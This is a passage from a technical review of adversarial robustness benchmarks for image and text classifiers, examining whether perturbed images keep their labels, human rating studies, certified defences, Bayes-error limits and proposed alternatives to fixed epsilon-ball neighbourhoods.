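It could also be too low. Suppose an attacked image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four raters picks one at random. The chance that at least two pick "horse" is 11 in 16, or 69%, so the rule would usually call this image a valid horse even if it didn't also accept the label from a single confident rater. The rule is much more lenient towards the original label than a majority vote.

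The three raters knew the dataset and the study's purpose, which may have helped them recognise blurry animals or may have made them quicker to see signs of an attack. With so few people, we can't tell how much the answers depend on who gave them. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater, but only 44% of its answers matched the original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images online as a quiz so that other people could add to the estimates.

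The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes the human score too high. If people made mistakes on just 2% of them, their estimated accuracy would drop from 90.5% to 89.0%. More importantly, AutoAttack failed to change the model's answer on these images, but the balls around them may still contain pictures that people would assign to another class, like the altered MNIST digits that robust models kept labelling as before. AutoAttack doesn't search for those pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their estimate isn't what people would score under a direct attack, and describe it as an upper bound.

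Removing the invalid images is also a problem, because finding one doesn't mean that the model is safe from valid attacks on the same photograph. AutoAttack stops once it finds a perturbation that fools the model, and that perturbation may ruin the picture. Another perturbation in the same ball might fool the model while leaving the horse clearly visible.

If valid attacks exist for all 727 photographs, the model's robust accuracy against valid attacks is still 73.71%. If they exist for none of them, it is

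(7,371 + 727) / 10,000 = 80.98%.

The corrected score of 79.49% is close to the top of this range. It excludes the 727 photographs, which in effect assumes that the model would do as well on them as on the rest. A better test would repeat the attack on those photographs and accept only images that people still recognised.

The corrected score is also hard to use for ranking models, because AutoAttack made these images against one particular model and would make different ones against another. If each model's own invalid images were excluded, the models would be evaluated on different sets of photographs. Excluding the same 727 photographs for every model would keep the set the same, but the test would still include any invalid images the attack produced from the remaining photographs for other models.

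### The predicted limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had a further reason to suspect that some of the errors were unavoidable. They had trained eight sizes of network, with between 6 million and 316 million adjustable parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted formulas to predict the test loss from the number of parameters N, the number of images D and the quality of the images. For a hypothetical generator of perfect training images, one formula is

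L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

Larger networks and more data shrink the first two terms towards zero, but the 0.48 remains. To convert the loss to accuracy under attack, they fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

With L = 0.48, this gives 89.8%. They note that this is close to the human estimate of 90.46%, and argue that we should expect a limit below 100% if attacks produce images that don't fit their labels. They also estimate that reaching the human score by enlarging current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

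The match between the two figures is less impressive than it seems, because the predicted limit depends on the formula and the images. Another formula fitted in the paper leaves a loss of 0.52, which the same line converts to an accuracy of 86.8%. With images from one of the best generators actually available, the first formula leaves a loss of 0.56, or 83.8%. These accuracies are based on an attack that takes less compute than AutoAttack and tends to give scores about one point higher. The first formula predicts only about 71% for the paper's largest network trained on 100 million of its best images, so the limit of 90% is almost 20 points beyond the data.

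The figures also describe different images. The human estimate uses images made to fool a model with 73.71% robust accuracy, while the predicted limit is for a far better model on images made to fool it. The leftover loss might come from invalid images, but wrong labels in the dataset or shortcomings of this type of network could also contribute. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test the pattern on other datasets and network designs.

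They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible on this benchmark. This is true for a model that labels images as people do, provided that some balls contain pictures of another class. But the benchmark counts the original label as correct even when people would choose a different one, so a model can exceed the human score by keeping the original label in those cases. Yang and colleagues reached a near-perfect score by training on the test images, which shows that invalid images don't put a mathematical limit on robust accuracy.

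### Whether better models will produce more invalid images

If a model agreed with people about every image, an attack could change its original label only by producing a picture that people would also label differently or couldn't label at all, so all its failures would be invalid. An attack on an undefended model usually finds a faint pattern that means nothing to people, so almost all of that model's failures are valid. The record model is between these two, with 28% of its failures judged invalid.

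We should therefore expect a larger share of failures to be invalid as models become more like people. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues support this, since perturbations made with robust networks changed what people saw much more often than equally large ones made with an ordinary network. The number of invalid images in the test set needn't rise at the same rate, because better models also fail less often. For a model that matched people perfectly, that number would equal the number of test photographs whose epsilon-ball contains an image with a different true label, but nobody knows how many there are.

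A model's score can improve because it learns to predict "horse" even when the perturbed picture has become a deer. AutoAttack then doesn't count that picture as a failure, so the raters never see it and find fewer invalid images. Two models could therefore have the same robust accuracy even though one had come to classify images more as people do and the other had become too invariant. Telling them apart requires labels for the pictures that the models get "right" as well as those they get "wrong".

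Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks on heavily trained models manipulate edges, textures and colours in more sophisticated ways. Their examples are persuasive, but the raters labelled only images made against one model, so the study can't measure a trend. Measuring one would require the same raters to label attacks on the same photographs, made against several models of increasing robustness.

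Invalid images may also affect training. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker 10-step attack used in training to the photograph of a horse, the result looked to people like either a horse or a dog. They suggest removing such images from the training data. We can't tell from one picture how common such images are, but it is direct evidence of the wrong labels that Dong and colleagues had inferred from overfitting.

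### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the model's prediction, whereas AutoAttack can miss one that does. An MNIST model published in 2019 has a certified accuracy of at least 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4, meaning that for at least that share of test digits, the model provably gives the test label to every image within the radius.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this model on digits they had altered within the same radius. On the 100 images made by their program, it gave the original label to 96% but matched the human labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 images edited by hand, it matched the human labels on 12%.

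The certified model agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones. A model that always repeated the original label would get the same scores, because people had changed the label on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. Any model that was completely robust at this radius, in the usual sense, would do just as badly, so the experiment didn't reveal a weakness specific to this model.

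Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of a certified defence, though they agree that the proof is mathematically correct. The proof establishes that the model's answer is constant throughout the ball. That answer is correct throughout the ball only if the label-preservation assumption also holds.

If the true class changes within the ball, the certificate guarantees that the model makes an error there. For example, a model that provably answers "3" everywhere in a ball must misclassify any image of a 5 in that ball. Improving the certificate or extending it to a larger radius can't correct this error, and a larger ball may contain more such images.

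The error-region risk compares the model's answer with the true class of the perturbed image, so it would count these mistakes. The model's robust accuracy by this measure is at most 12% on the 50 hand-edited digits, even though the certificate guarantees 87% on the test set by the usual measure. The 12% is only six images, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 75 points.

Certificates are still useful at small enough radii. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x) and the ball contains no unlabelable images, a model that classifies x correctly and is proven to give the same prediction across the ball is guaranteed to be correct on the whole ball. The mistake in the MNIST case was to certify at a radius large enough for a person with an image editor to turn most digits into other digits.

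### Limits from Bayes error

Some researchers have tried to calculate the highest robust accuracy that any model could reach. The starting point is Bayes error, which is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier:

E[ 1 − max over k of p(k | x) ].

Here p(k | x) is the probability that input x has label k. If a blurred picture is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, even the best guess is wrong 30% of the time. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, note that such ambiguity affects CIFAR-10, because people who relabelled the dataset gave uncertain labels to over a third of its images.

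Requiring a constant answer throughout a ball increases the unavoidable error. Zhang and Sun describe how to calculate this error in two steps. They first move each input at random within its ball, keep its label, and find the Bayes error of the resulting data. They then count every input in a zone around the class boundary as an error, since a model can't give a constant answer there.

In the earlier threshold example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true class changes at 0.5, and an attacker can move an input by 0.1. Each input's label is certain, so the ordinary Bayes error is 0. Blurring mixes the two classes between 0.4 and 0.6 and raises the Bayes error to 0.05. The second step counts every input in that zone as an error, which raises it to 0.20. No model can therefore have a robust accuracy above 80%, the same limit we found by pairing inputs on either side of the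 threshold.

In the example, the limit comes entirely from requiring the original label on both sides of the true boundary, so ambiguous data isn't the only possible cause of this kind of limit.

For CIFAR-10, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* gives an upper limit of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy. The best certified result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which by this estimate left little room for improvement.

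The record model's score of 73.71% can conflict with this limit only if the limit applies at a radius of 8/255 or less, because a larger ball makes the task harder. If it does, either AutoAttack is missing errors on about 6% of the images or the limit is too low. The limit seems easier to doubt, since it requires an estimate of how the classes overlap among all possible photographs, while the score concerns only 10,000 particular ones. Yang and colleagues showed that a model can be almost perfectly robust on those 10,000.

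Zhang and Sun also study a weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness, which allows the model's output to change on a small share κ of the points in the neighbourhood. They prove that the limit on accuracy rises as κ does. In the threshold example, suppose perturbations are spread evenly over the ball and κ is 0.1. An input 0.08 from the threshold now passes, because only a tenth of its neighbours are on the other side. The perfect classifier's error falls from 0.20 to 0.16, and with κ at 0.25 it falls to 0.10.

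This requirement may be enough when perturbations occur by chance, as with sensor noise. Zhang and Sun compare it to aviation safety certification, which allows a small probability of failure. It is much less reassuring against an attacker, who can search for the points it does not cover.

### High scores and human judgement

The studies described so far keep the perturbed image inside the epsilon-ball. Reznik and colleagues instead used an image generator called BigGAN to make pictures that robust ImageNet models would classify differently from one another. Because these pictures don't come from an epsilon-ball, we can't use them to estimate how often the ball contains a picture of another class, but we can use them to check whether models with high robust accuracy categorise images as people do.

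A search program made each picture by adjusting 130 numbers that controlled the generator. Of these, 128 determined the picture's details and two determined the mix of classes that the two models were meant to assign to it. For each combination of models and classes, the researchers made at least eight attempts and kept the three pictures on which the models disagreed most strongly.

On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the four models' robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Yet each model agreed with people only about half the time on pictures made so that it and another model would classify them differently. The model with the highest robust accuracy had no advantage over the one with the lowest, which suggests that robust accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether a model's categories are human-like. When Reznik and colleagues also took account of how confident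 the models and the people were, they found weak agreement with people for the two convolutional networks, an older type of design. One of these had the lowest robust accuracy of the four models.

All four models agreed with people more often than chance on images designed to make two other models disagree, but less often than people agreed with one another. The same was true on average of the 17 models that were not used to make the images. Those 17 were among the 24 highest-ranked models on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard in February 2025.

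## Neighbourhoods proposed in place of the fixed ball

A replacement for the fixed ball has to specify which altered images keep the original label, but nobody can evaluate the true labelling function O on all of them. Each proposal therefore uses a substitute for O, such as the model's own predictions or the labels of nearby training images, and any errors in the substitute carry over to the neighbourhood.

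### A radius for each training image

The distance to the true boundary, ε*(x), differs from image to image, so the smallest change to the usual method is to keep the ball and vary its radius. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, illustrate the need for this with a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird whose 8/255 ball contains images that look like a deer. Another photograph, of a deer, still looks like a deer after much larger changes. Ideally, they would set each radius just below ε*(x), as large as possible without including images of another class.

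Since they don't know ε*(x), they estimate it from the network they are training. The program stores a radius for every training image and updates it on each pass through the data:

1. Attack the image with PGD at slightly more than the stored radius. If the network still predicts the recorded label, choose the larger radius.
2. If it doesn't, attack again at the stored radius, and keep that radius if the network now predicts the recorded label.
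3. If both attacks succeed, choose a slightly smaller radius.

The stored radius then moves part of the way towards the chosen one. Training usually starts with about ten passes at a fixed radius. Without them, the radii would shrink towards zero, because almost any attack fools an untrained network.

This method counts every successful attack as a change of class, but PGD finds inputs where the model's answer changes, and O may not change there. As a result, the ball shrinks where the model is fragile and grows where the model is already too invariant. In the earlier example, an input is a pair of numbers and its true class is the sign of x₁, so the point (0.3, 0) has an ε* of 0.3. If the network predicts the sign of x₁ − 2x₂, an L∞ change of 0.1 is enough to fool it, so the radius shrinks towards 0.1. If the network's boundary is at x₁ = −0.15, the radius grows towards 0.45, and training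 labels the negative inputs inside the ball as positive.

Training with adaptive radii instead of a fixed radius of 8/255 still raised a small standard network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images from 83.2% to 87.3%. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. A smaller average radius can't fully explain this, because Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and none achieved as good a combination of the two accuracies.

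On ImageNet, where the fixed radius was 16/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 51.0% to 62.7%. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.1% to 54.6% at 8/255 but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% at 16/255. These attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong class.

It is unclear how much of the 13-point loss matters, because if some balls of radius 16/255 contain other classes, the adaptive model may be right about some of the images it is counted as getting wrong. Balaji and colleagues looked at a selection of training images and found that those with small radii were often ambiguous and turned into another class at 16/255, while those with large radii kept their class. This supports the method, but the researchers judged the images themselves, without independent raters, and gave no count.

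### Cells around training points

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, do without a radius. They let the attacker move a training image x anywhere inside its Voronoi cell, which contains every point at least as close to x as to any other training image z:

Vor(x) = { x′ : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ for every other z }.

In practice, the method ignores other images of the same class, since moving an image of a horse towards another horse does no harm, and checks only the ten nearest images from each of the other classes. It needs only a labelled training set and a norm. It assumes that every point has the same true class as the nearest training image, which is the nearest-neighbour rule.

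The two-coordinate example shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose there are three correctly labelled training points: A = (0.3, 0) is positive, while B = (−0.5, 0) and C = (−0.2, 2) are negative. The table shows which cell each of four new inputs falls in under L2.

| Input | True class | Nearest training point | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | positive | A, at 0.10 | positive |
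| (−0.4, 1) | negative | B, at 1.00 | negative |
| (−0.05, 0) | negative | A, at 0.35 | positive |
| (0.3, 5) | positive | C, at 3.04 | negative |

The third input gets the wrong label because A and B aren't equally far from the true boundary, so the edge between their cells is at −0.1 instead of 0. The fourth gets the wrong label because C happens to have a large second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the class. Without C in the data, (0.3, 5) would be in A's cell and get the right label. A small ball around A doesn't mislabel (0.3, 5) because it doesn't reach that far, but the cells label every point in the space, however far from the data.

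For photographs this is a serious weakness, because the nearest CIFAR-10 training image usually shows something else.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue for cells because balls cover too little of the space. They model each class as a low-dimensional sheet in a high-dimensional space, since photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. A robust model should be right everywhere within ε of the sheet, but balls around a limited number of training points cover almost none of that region. For two flat, parallel sheets of dimension k, they prove that a method guaranteed to be right only inside its balls needs on the order of 2^(k/2) times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier. For k = 20, that is about a thousand times as many. The theorem assumes that everything within ε of a sheet has that sheet's label, so it compares how efficiently methods extend labels to nearby points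 without testing whether those labels are correct.

Using cells also doesn't remove any of the wrong labels in the usual ball. Suppose the nearest training image of another class is at distance D from x. Any point within D/2 of x is at least D/2 from every training image of another class, so it stays in x's cell. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, D/2 is larger than the usual L∞ budget, so every cell contains the whole usual ball, including any digit in it that people read differently from x.

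Training with the cells did make models more robust in the usual sense. On MNIST, the model trained this way kept 76.3% accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the two methods had the same average accuracy across the radii tested, and the model trained with cells was less accurate on unaltered images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used only two simple gradient attacks, so stronger ones might lower all these scores.

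The MNIST result may not be desirable. A model that keeps the original label for most digits at a radius of 0.4 may well wrongly keep it for the hand-edited digits that people read as other digits.

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) restricts the adversary to the part of the epsilon-ball around x that lies in x's Voronoi cell, the region closer to x than to any other data point. This prevents conflicting labels where balls of different classes overlap. On CIFAR-10, balls of different classes don't overlap at the usual perturbation budgets, so trimming them along the boundaries between classes removes nothing.

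### Regions drawn from the true distribution

Voronoi cells depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, define similar regions using the whole data distribution. With two classes, let S be the set of all inputs that the distribution can produce whose most probable label isn't that of x, counting ties. The region around x is

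V(x) = { x′ : dist(x, x′) < dist(x′, S) },

so it contains every point that is closer to x than to any input of the other class.

Suppose an input is a single number, its true class changes at 0, and the data cover the whole line. For x = 0.3, the region is everything above 0.15. It extends halfway to the boundary on one side and without limit on the other, whereas a ball extends equally far in both directions. It can't contain a negative input, because every negative input is in S and so at distance 0 from it. If the data cover every possible input and the most probable label is always the true one, the region around an example never contains an input of a different true class.

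This fails when the data has gaps. If the distribution produces no inputs between −1 and 0.2, the region around 0.3 extends down to −0.35, and all points between −0.35 and 0 get the wrong label. The altered MNIST digits that people relabelled lie in such gaps.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri build a classifier for these regions that gives the Bayes-optimal label to any input the distribution can produce, and gives any other input the label of the nearest one the distribution can produce. They prove that its accuracy against an attacker confined to these regions equals the highest accuracy any classifier can have without an attacker. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict here because no input lies in regions that require different labels. They also prove that no classifier can match this accuracy over regions that are larger around every input, although a classifier could match it over regions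 that are larger around some inputs by giving up robustness around others.

Ordinary methods can learn this classifier from enough data. A nearest-neighbour vote approaches it if the number of neighbours voting grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but shrinks as a share of them. Histogram classifiers, which divide the space into boxes and take a vote in each, fail because a box in a gap never receives any examples.

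In an artificial problem with 20% of the labels flipped, a suitable classifier approached the maximum possible accuracy of 80% even when an attacker could search a half-scale version of each region. Each result averaged three trials with only 20 test points each. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri could run this test because they had designed the distribution. S is unknown for photographs, and they say that the regions cannot be computed in practice.

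### Treating class-changing perturbations separately

All the neighbourhoods so far give every input inside them the label of x. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, keep the fixed ball but split its contents into an oracle-invariant set and an oracle-sensitive set:

OI(x) = { x′ in the ball : O(x′) = O(x) }

OS(x) = { x′ in the ball : O(x′) ≠ O(x) }

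They want a model to keep the original label on the first set and to follow O on the second. Where no label fits, the model may give any answer.

Addepalli and colleagues concentrate on a radius of 16/255 for CIFAR-10, where some attacked images look partly like another class and others look unchanged. Ordinary adversarial training works poorly at this radius. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one network's accuracy on unaltered images from 81% to 65%. In one of their examples, a frog looks partly like a deer after the attack, but the network is still trained to label it "frog".

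Having people sort images into the two sets during training would cost too much, so Addepalli and colleagues generate each set with a method that should produce mostly images of that type. Training is ordinary until the radius reaches 12/255, then alternates between the two sets.

For class-changing perturbations, they rely on the fact that large perturbations made with a robust network tend to look like another class. They attack x with a large perturbation Δ and use the network's own prediction on the result as a substitute for O. They then cut the perturbation back to the current radius and train the network to output a mixture,

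α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + Δ),

where f now gives a probability for each class. Suppose α is 0.8, and the network gives the original picture probabilities of 0.90 for frog and 0.05 for deer, and the heavily perturbed one 0.20 and 0.70. The target is then 0.76 for frog and 0.18 for deer, so the network may become less sure of "frog" as the picture changes.

For class-preserving perturbations, the attack searches for an image that fools the network but stays close to the original under LPIPS, a learned distance explained below. The target is then the network's prediction for the original image.

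With a large network, this method matched the leading earlier one on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at about 85% accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it scored 58.0% and the earlier method scored 56.2%. At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues chose two attacks that don't use gradients, because the images these attacks produce usually keep their class. Their method scored 35.3% under these attacks, compared with 30.9% for the earlier one.

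The separate treatment doesn't explain the whole improvement. In a smaller network, switching it off lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 80.2% to 77.2%, but at 16/255 it raised accuracy from 22.7% to 24.9% under a gradient attack and from 31.2% to 32.0% under one of the gradient-free attacks. If the gradient attack changes some images' class, a model that follows O should lose accuracy under it. But the gradient-free attack should produce few such images, so the small loss there looks more like a real loss of robustness. The researchers judged by eye which images had changed class, so these numbers can't show whether the model is better aligned or merely less robust.

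The cut-off is also too high for some pictures. Addepalli and colleagues treat attacks up to 12/255 as imperceptible, but in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people no longer recognised the horse after a change of at most 8/255. No single cut-off can suit every picture. In Addepalli and colleagues' examples, attacks changed the apparent class of low-contrast pictures at radii where high-contrast pictures kept theirs. Contrast might therefore help to predict ε*(x), although they offer this only as a hypothesis.

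### Distances learned by neural networks

Pixel norms order images badly, so other researchers have kept the ball and changed the distance. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes two images. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use it to define a neighbourhood. They pass an image through a convolutional network and record the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. After scaling them so that no layer dominates through its size, they join them into one long list, φ(x). The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their lists:

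d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

In the original version of LPIPS, human judgements determined how much weight each activation received. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out, because the distance agrees well with people even without them. An image x′ is then an adversarial example for x if

f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The neural perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues has the same form as the norm-bounded definition, but it measures the distance d between network activations instead of pixels. It also gives every image within ε of x the label of x. This assumes that people can't tell apart images separated by a small d, and that images people can't tell apart share a class. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the point at which people notice a difference may vary between images, but they use a single ε.

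They trained a network on attacks within this neighbourhood and tested it on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, against five kinds of attack it had not seen in training. Two used L2 and L∞ limits, and the other three bent the image, recoloured it or altered its JPEG compression. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five attacks. The network scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for one trained under L2 and 0.5% for one trained under L∞. A learned distance can therefore cover changes that a pixel norm misses.

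The learned neighbourhood also contains stronger attacks than the older neighbourhoods do. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed for it reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier in their study to 2.4%. They also asked online participants how noticeable seven kinds of perturbation were and found that LPIPS correlated well with the answers. But the neighbourhood excludes easily visible changes by design, even those that preserve the class, such as a sticker on a road sign.

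Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the neighbourhood from data. They train a generator on pairs of images in which one is an altered version of the other, such as the same scene under two different lamps. The generator takes an image and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The neighbourhood of x is everything the generator can produce from x while the norm of z stays below a limit. This suits changes that nobody can write down as a formula, like shifts in lighting. The method assumes that both images in each pair have the same class, and that the generator preserves the class for values of z that no pair covered. If the training pairs contain only lighting changes, the learned set will be of little use against rotations.

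### How a learned distance can go wrong

By Tramèr and colleagues' lemma, a distance that always put members of the same class closer together than members of different classes would give a perfect classifier. LPIPS measures similarity with an imperfect network, so an attacker can look for images on which that network is wrong.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the network extracts one feature, φ(x) = x₁ + x₂, while the true class is still the sign of x₁. The points (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0.6) have opposite classes, but both have a feature value of 0.3, so the learned distance between them is zero and even the smallest ball around one contains the other. Meanwhile, (0.3, 5) has the same class as (0.3, 0) but is at distance 5. Like the pixel ball, the learned ball can include points of another class and exclude points of the same class, though it does so in different places. An attacker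 who can calculate gradients through φ can search for such points directly.

Addepalli and colleagues ran into this problem when they needed a distance to separate perturbations that change the class from those that don't. LPIPS based on AlexNet, the standard network used in earlier work, failed to tell the two apart. LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network worked much better, but the similarity it measures depends on the neighbourhood used to train that network, which was an epsilon-ball. The attacks on DreamSim showed that newer distances are vulnerable too.

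Most recently, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures of the difference between an attacked image and its original with people's ratings of how modified the attacked image looked. TOPIQ agreed with people most consistently, but its correlation with their ratings was rarely above 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the six attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that LPIPS agreed well with people on the perturbations they tested, but the newer attacks recolour objects or redraw parts of the scene. A distance that works for one family of changes may therefore be a poor measure of another.

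### Asking people about each image

The alternative to approximating O is to ask people. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no distance limit. An attacker could submit any picture that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and won if a model confidently gave the wrong answer. Models could decline to answer doubtful pictures. Requiring unambiguous pictures handles the true boundary well, because a picture that might be either doesn't count. However, people have to judge the submissions, so a program can't generate and score thousands of them on its own.

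SCOOTER is a protocol for running such human studies. Fazlija and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as an attacked image that the model misclassifies, even though it classified the original correctly and people's most common label is the same for both. People's average rating of how modified the attacked images look must also be within a small tolerance of their average rating for real images.

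Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and spot the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six further items checked whether they were paying attention. The researchers invited 599 people and obtained usable sets of ratings from 346, for a total of 34,600 individual ratings.

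The study used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by less than a set amount, here 0.2 points. An ordinary test may find no significant difference just because there are too few ratings. The table gives the results for six attacks on an adversarially trained network. The first three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

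| Attack | Share of images that fooled the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points on a scale 4 points wide leave little doubt that people see a difference, though failing the test doesn't prove it. Natural Color Fool, the attack that fooled the network most often, was also the easiest for people to spot. Earlier papers had claimed that such attacks were imperceptible, often relying on automated quality scores, several of which ranked Natural Color Fool best.

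These ratings don't establish whether the class changed, because the definition requires people's label to stay the same and participants only said whether a picture looked modified. A badly recoloured picture of a lizard still shows a lizard, so an attack can fail this test and preserve the class. An attack could also pass the test and change the class. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, and it would be useful to ask people what the new images show.

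Human ratings are also slow to collect, although a full study of one attack costs only about £215. Having OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every picture would cost about $5. GPT-4o spotted 95% of the images from Natural Color Fool but did worst on AdvPP, the attack that comes closest to fooling people, where it spotted only 29%.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked people the more relevant question of what the picture shows. They tested 36 image models against attacks that include corruptions, changes of artistic style and coloured geometric masks laid over the picture. To check that the masked pictures kept their class, six people sorted pictures into ten categories. They saw 25 pictures at each of four mask levels, from no mask to about half opacity, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level.

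This is good evidence that one mask leaves most pictures recognisable, but it covers only that mask. The ten categories were also visually distinct, whereas the models normally chose among 1,000 ImageNet classes. Someone who can tell that a masked picture shows a dog and not a church may still be unable to name the breed. At 93% accuracy, a few pictures in each hundred could also be unreadable. Those pictures hardly affect Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison of average failure rates across models, but they would matter for a claim that a model should get every masked picture right.

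### Edits to text

Text has no equivalent of an invisible change, and a single word can reverse the label. Replacing "hardly" with "highly" in "the plot is hardly original" turns a complaint into praise. Attacks on text classifiers often swap words for others that appear in similar contexts, but opposites such as "good" and "bad" also appear in similar contexts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading attacks of this kind and found that the changes often altered the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. Tightening the attacks' limits to match what people accepted as the same meaning cut the success rate by more than 70 percentage points. The *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark paper (2021) likewise found that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators.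 Most of the apparent failures on text therefore came from neighbourhoods that allowed the meaning to change, and human checking became part of building the benchmark.

### Starting from the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues propose defining the permitted inputs by what an attacker wants and can do. In their example of the illegal boxing stream, the person running the stream may alter the video in any way that viewers will tolerate. Someone sending malware needs the file to run, and someone unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything. None of these attackers is given an image and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a convincing security problem in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable and didn't find one. Even the popular example of stickers on a stop sign is doubtful, since a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

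This approach can make the true label much easier to determine. Running the altered file may be enough, as with the malicious PDF files. Viewers can say whether a video still shows the match, and a small change in its quality won't affect their answer. However, each application needs its own rules, attacks and often judges, so a result for copyright filters is weak evidence about spam filters.

The usual defence of the fixed ball is that anyone can apply it. Separate groups can test their models at 8/255 with the same program and compare the results, and another group can show that a model is weaker than its creators thought. Addepalli and colleagues accept that finding a distance that matches human perception is as hard as building a model that matches human labels, and they take this as a reason to keep studying well-defined norms. Research on alternatives partly supports their position.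 Balaji and colleagues varied the radius in training, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell discarded it, but both groups used fixed L∞ radii to compare their models with other people's.

A comparison measures robustness only to the attacks it includes. The L∞-trained network that scored 0.5% against the five attacks used by Laidlaw and colleagues could have ranked well on an L∞ leaderboard, but that ranking would have been almost useless to someone choosing a model for a copyright filter.
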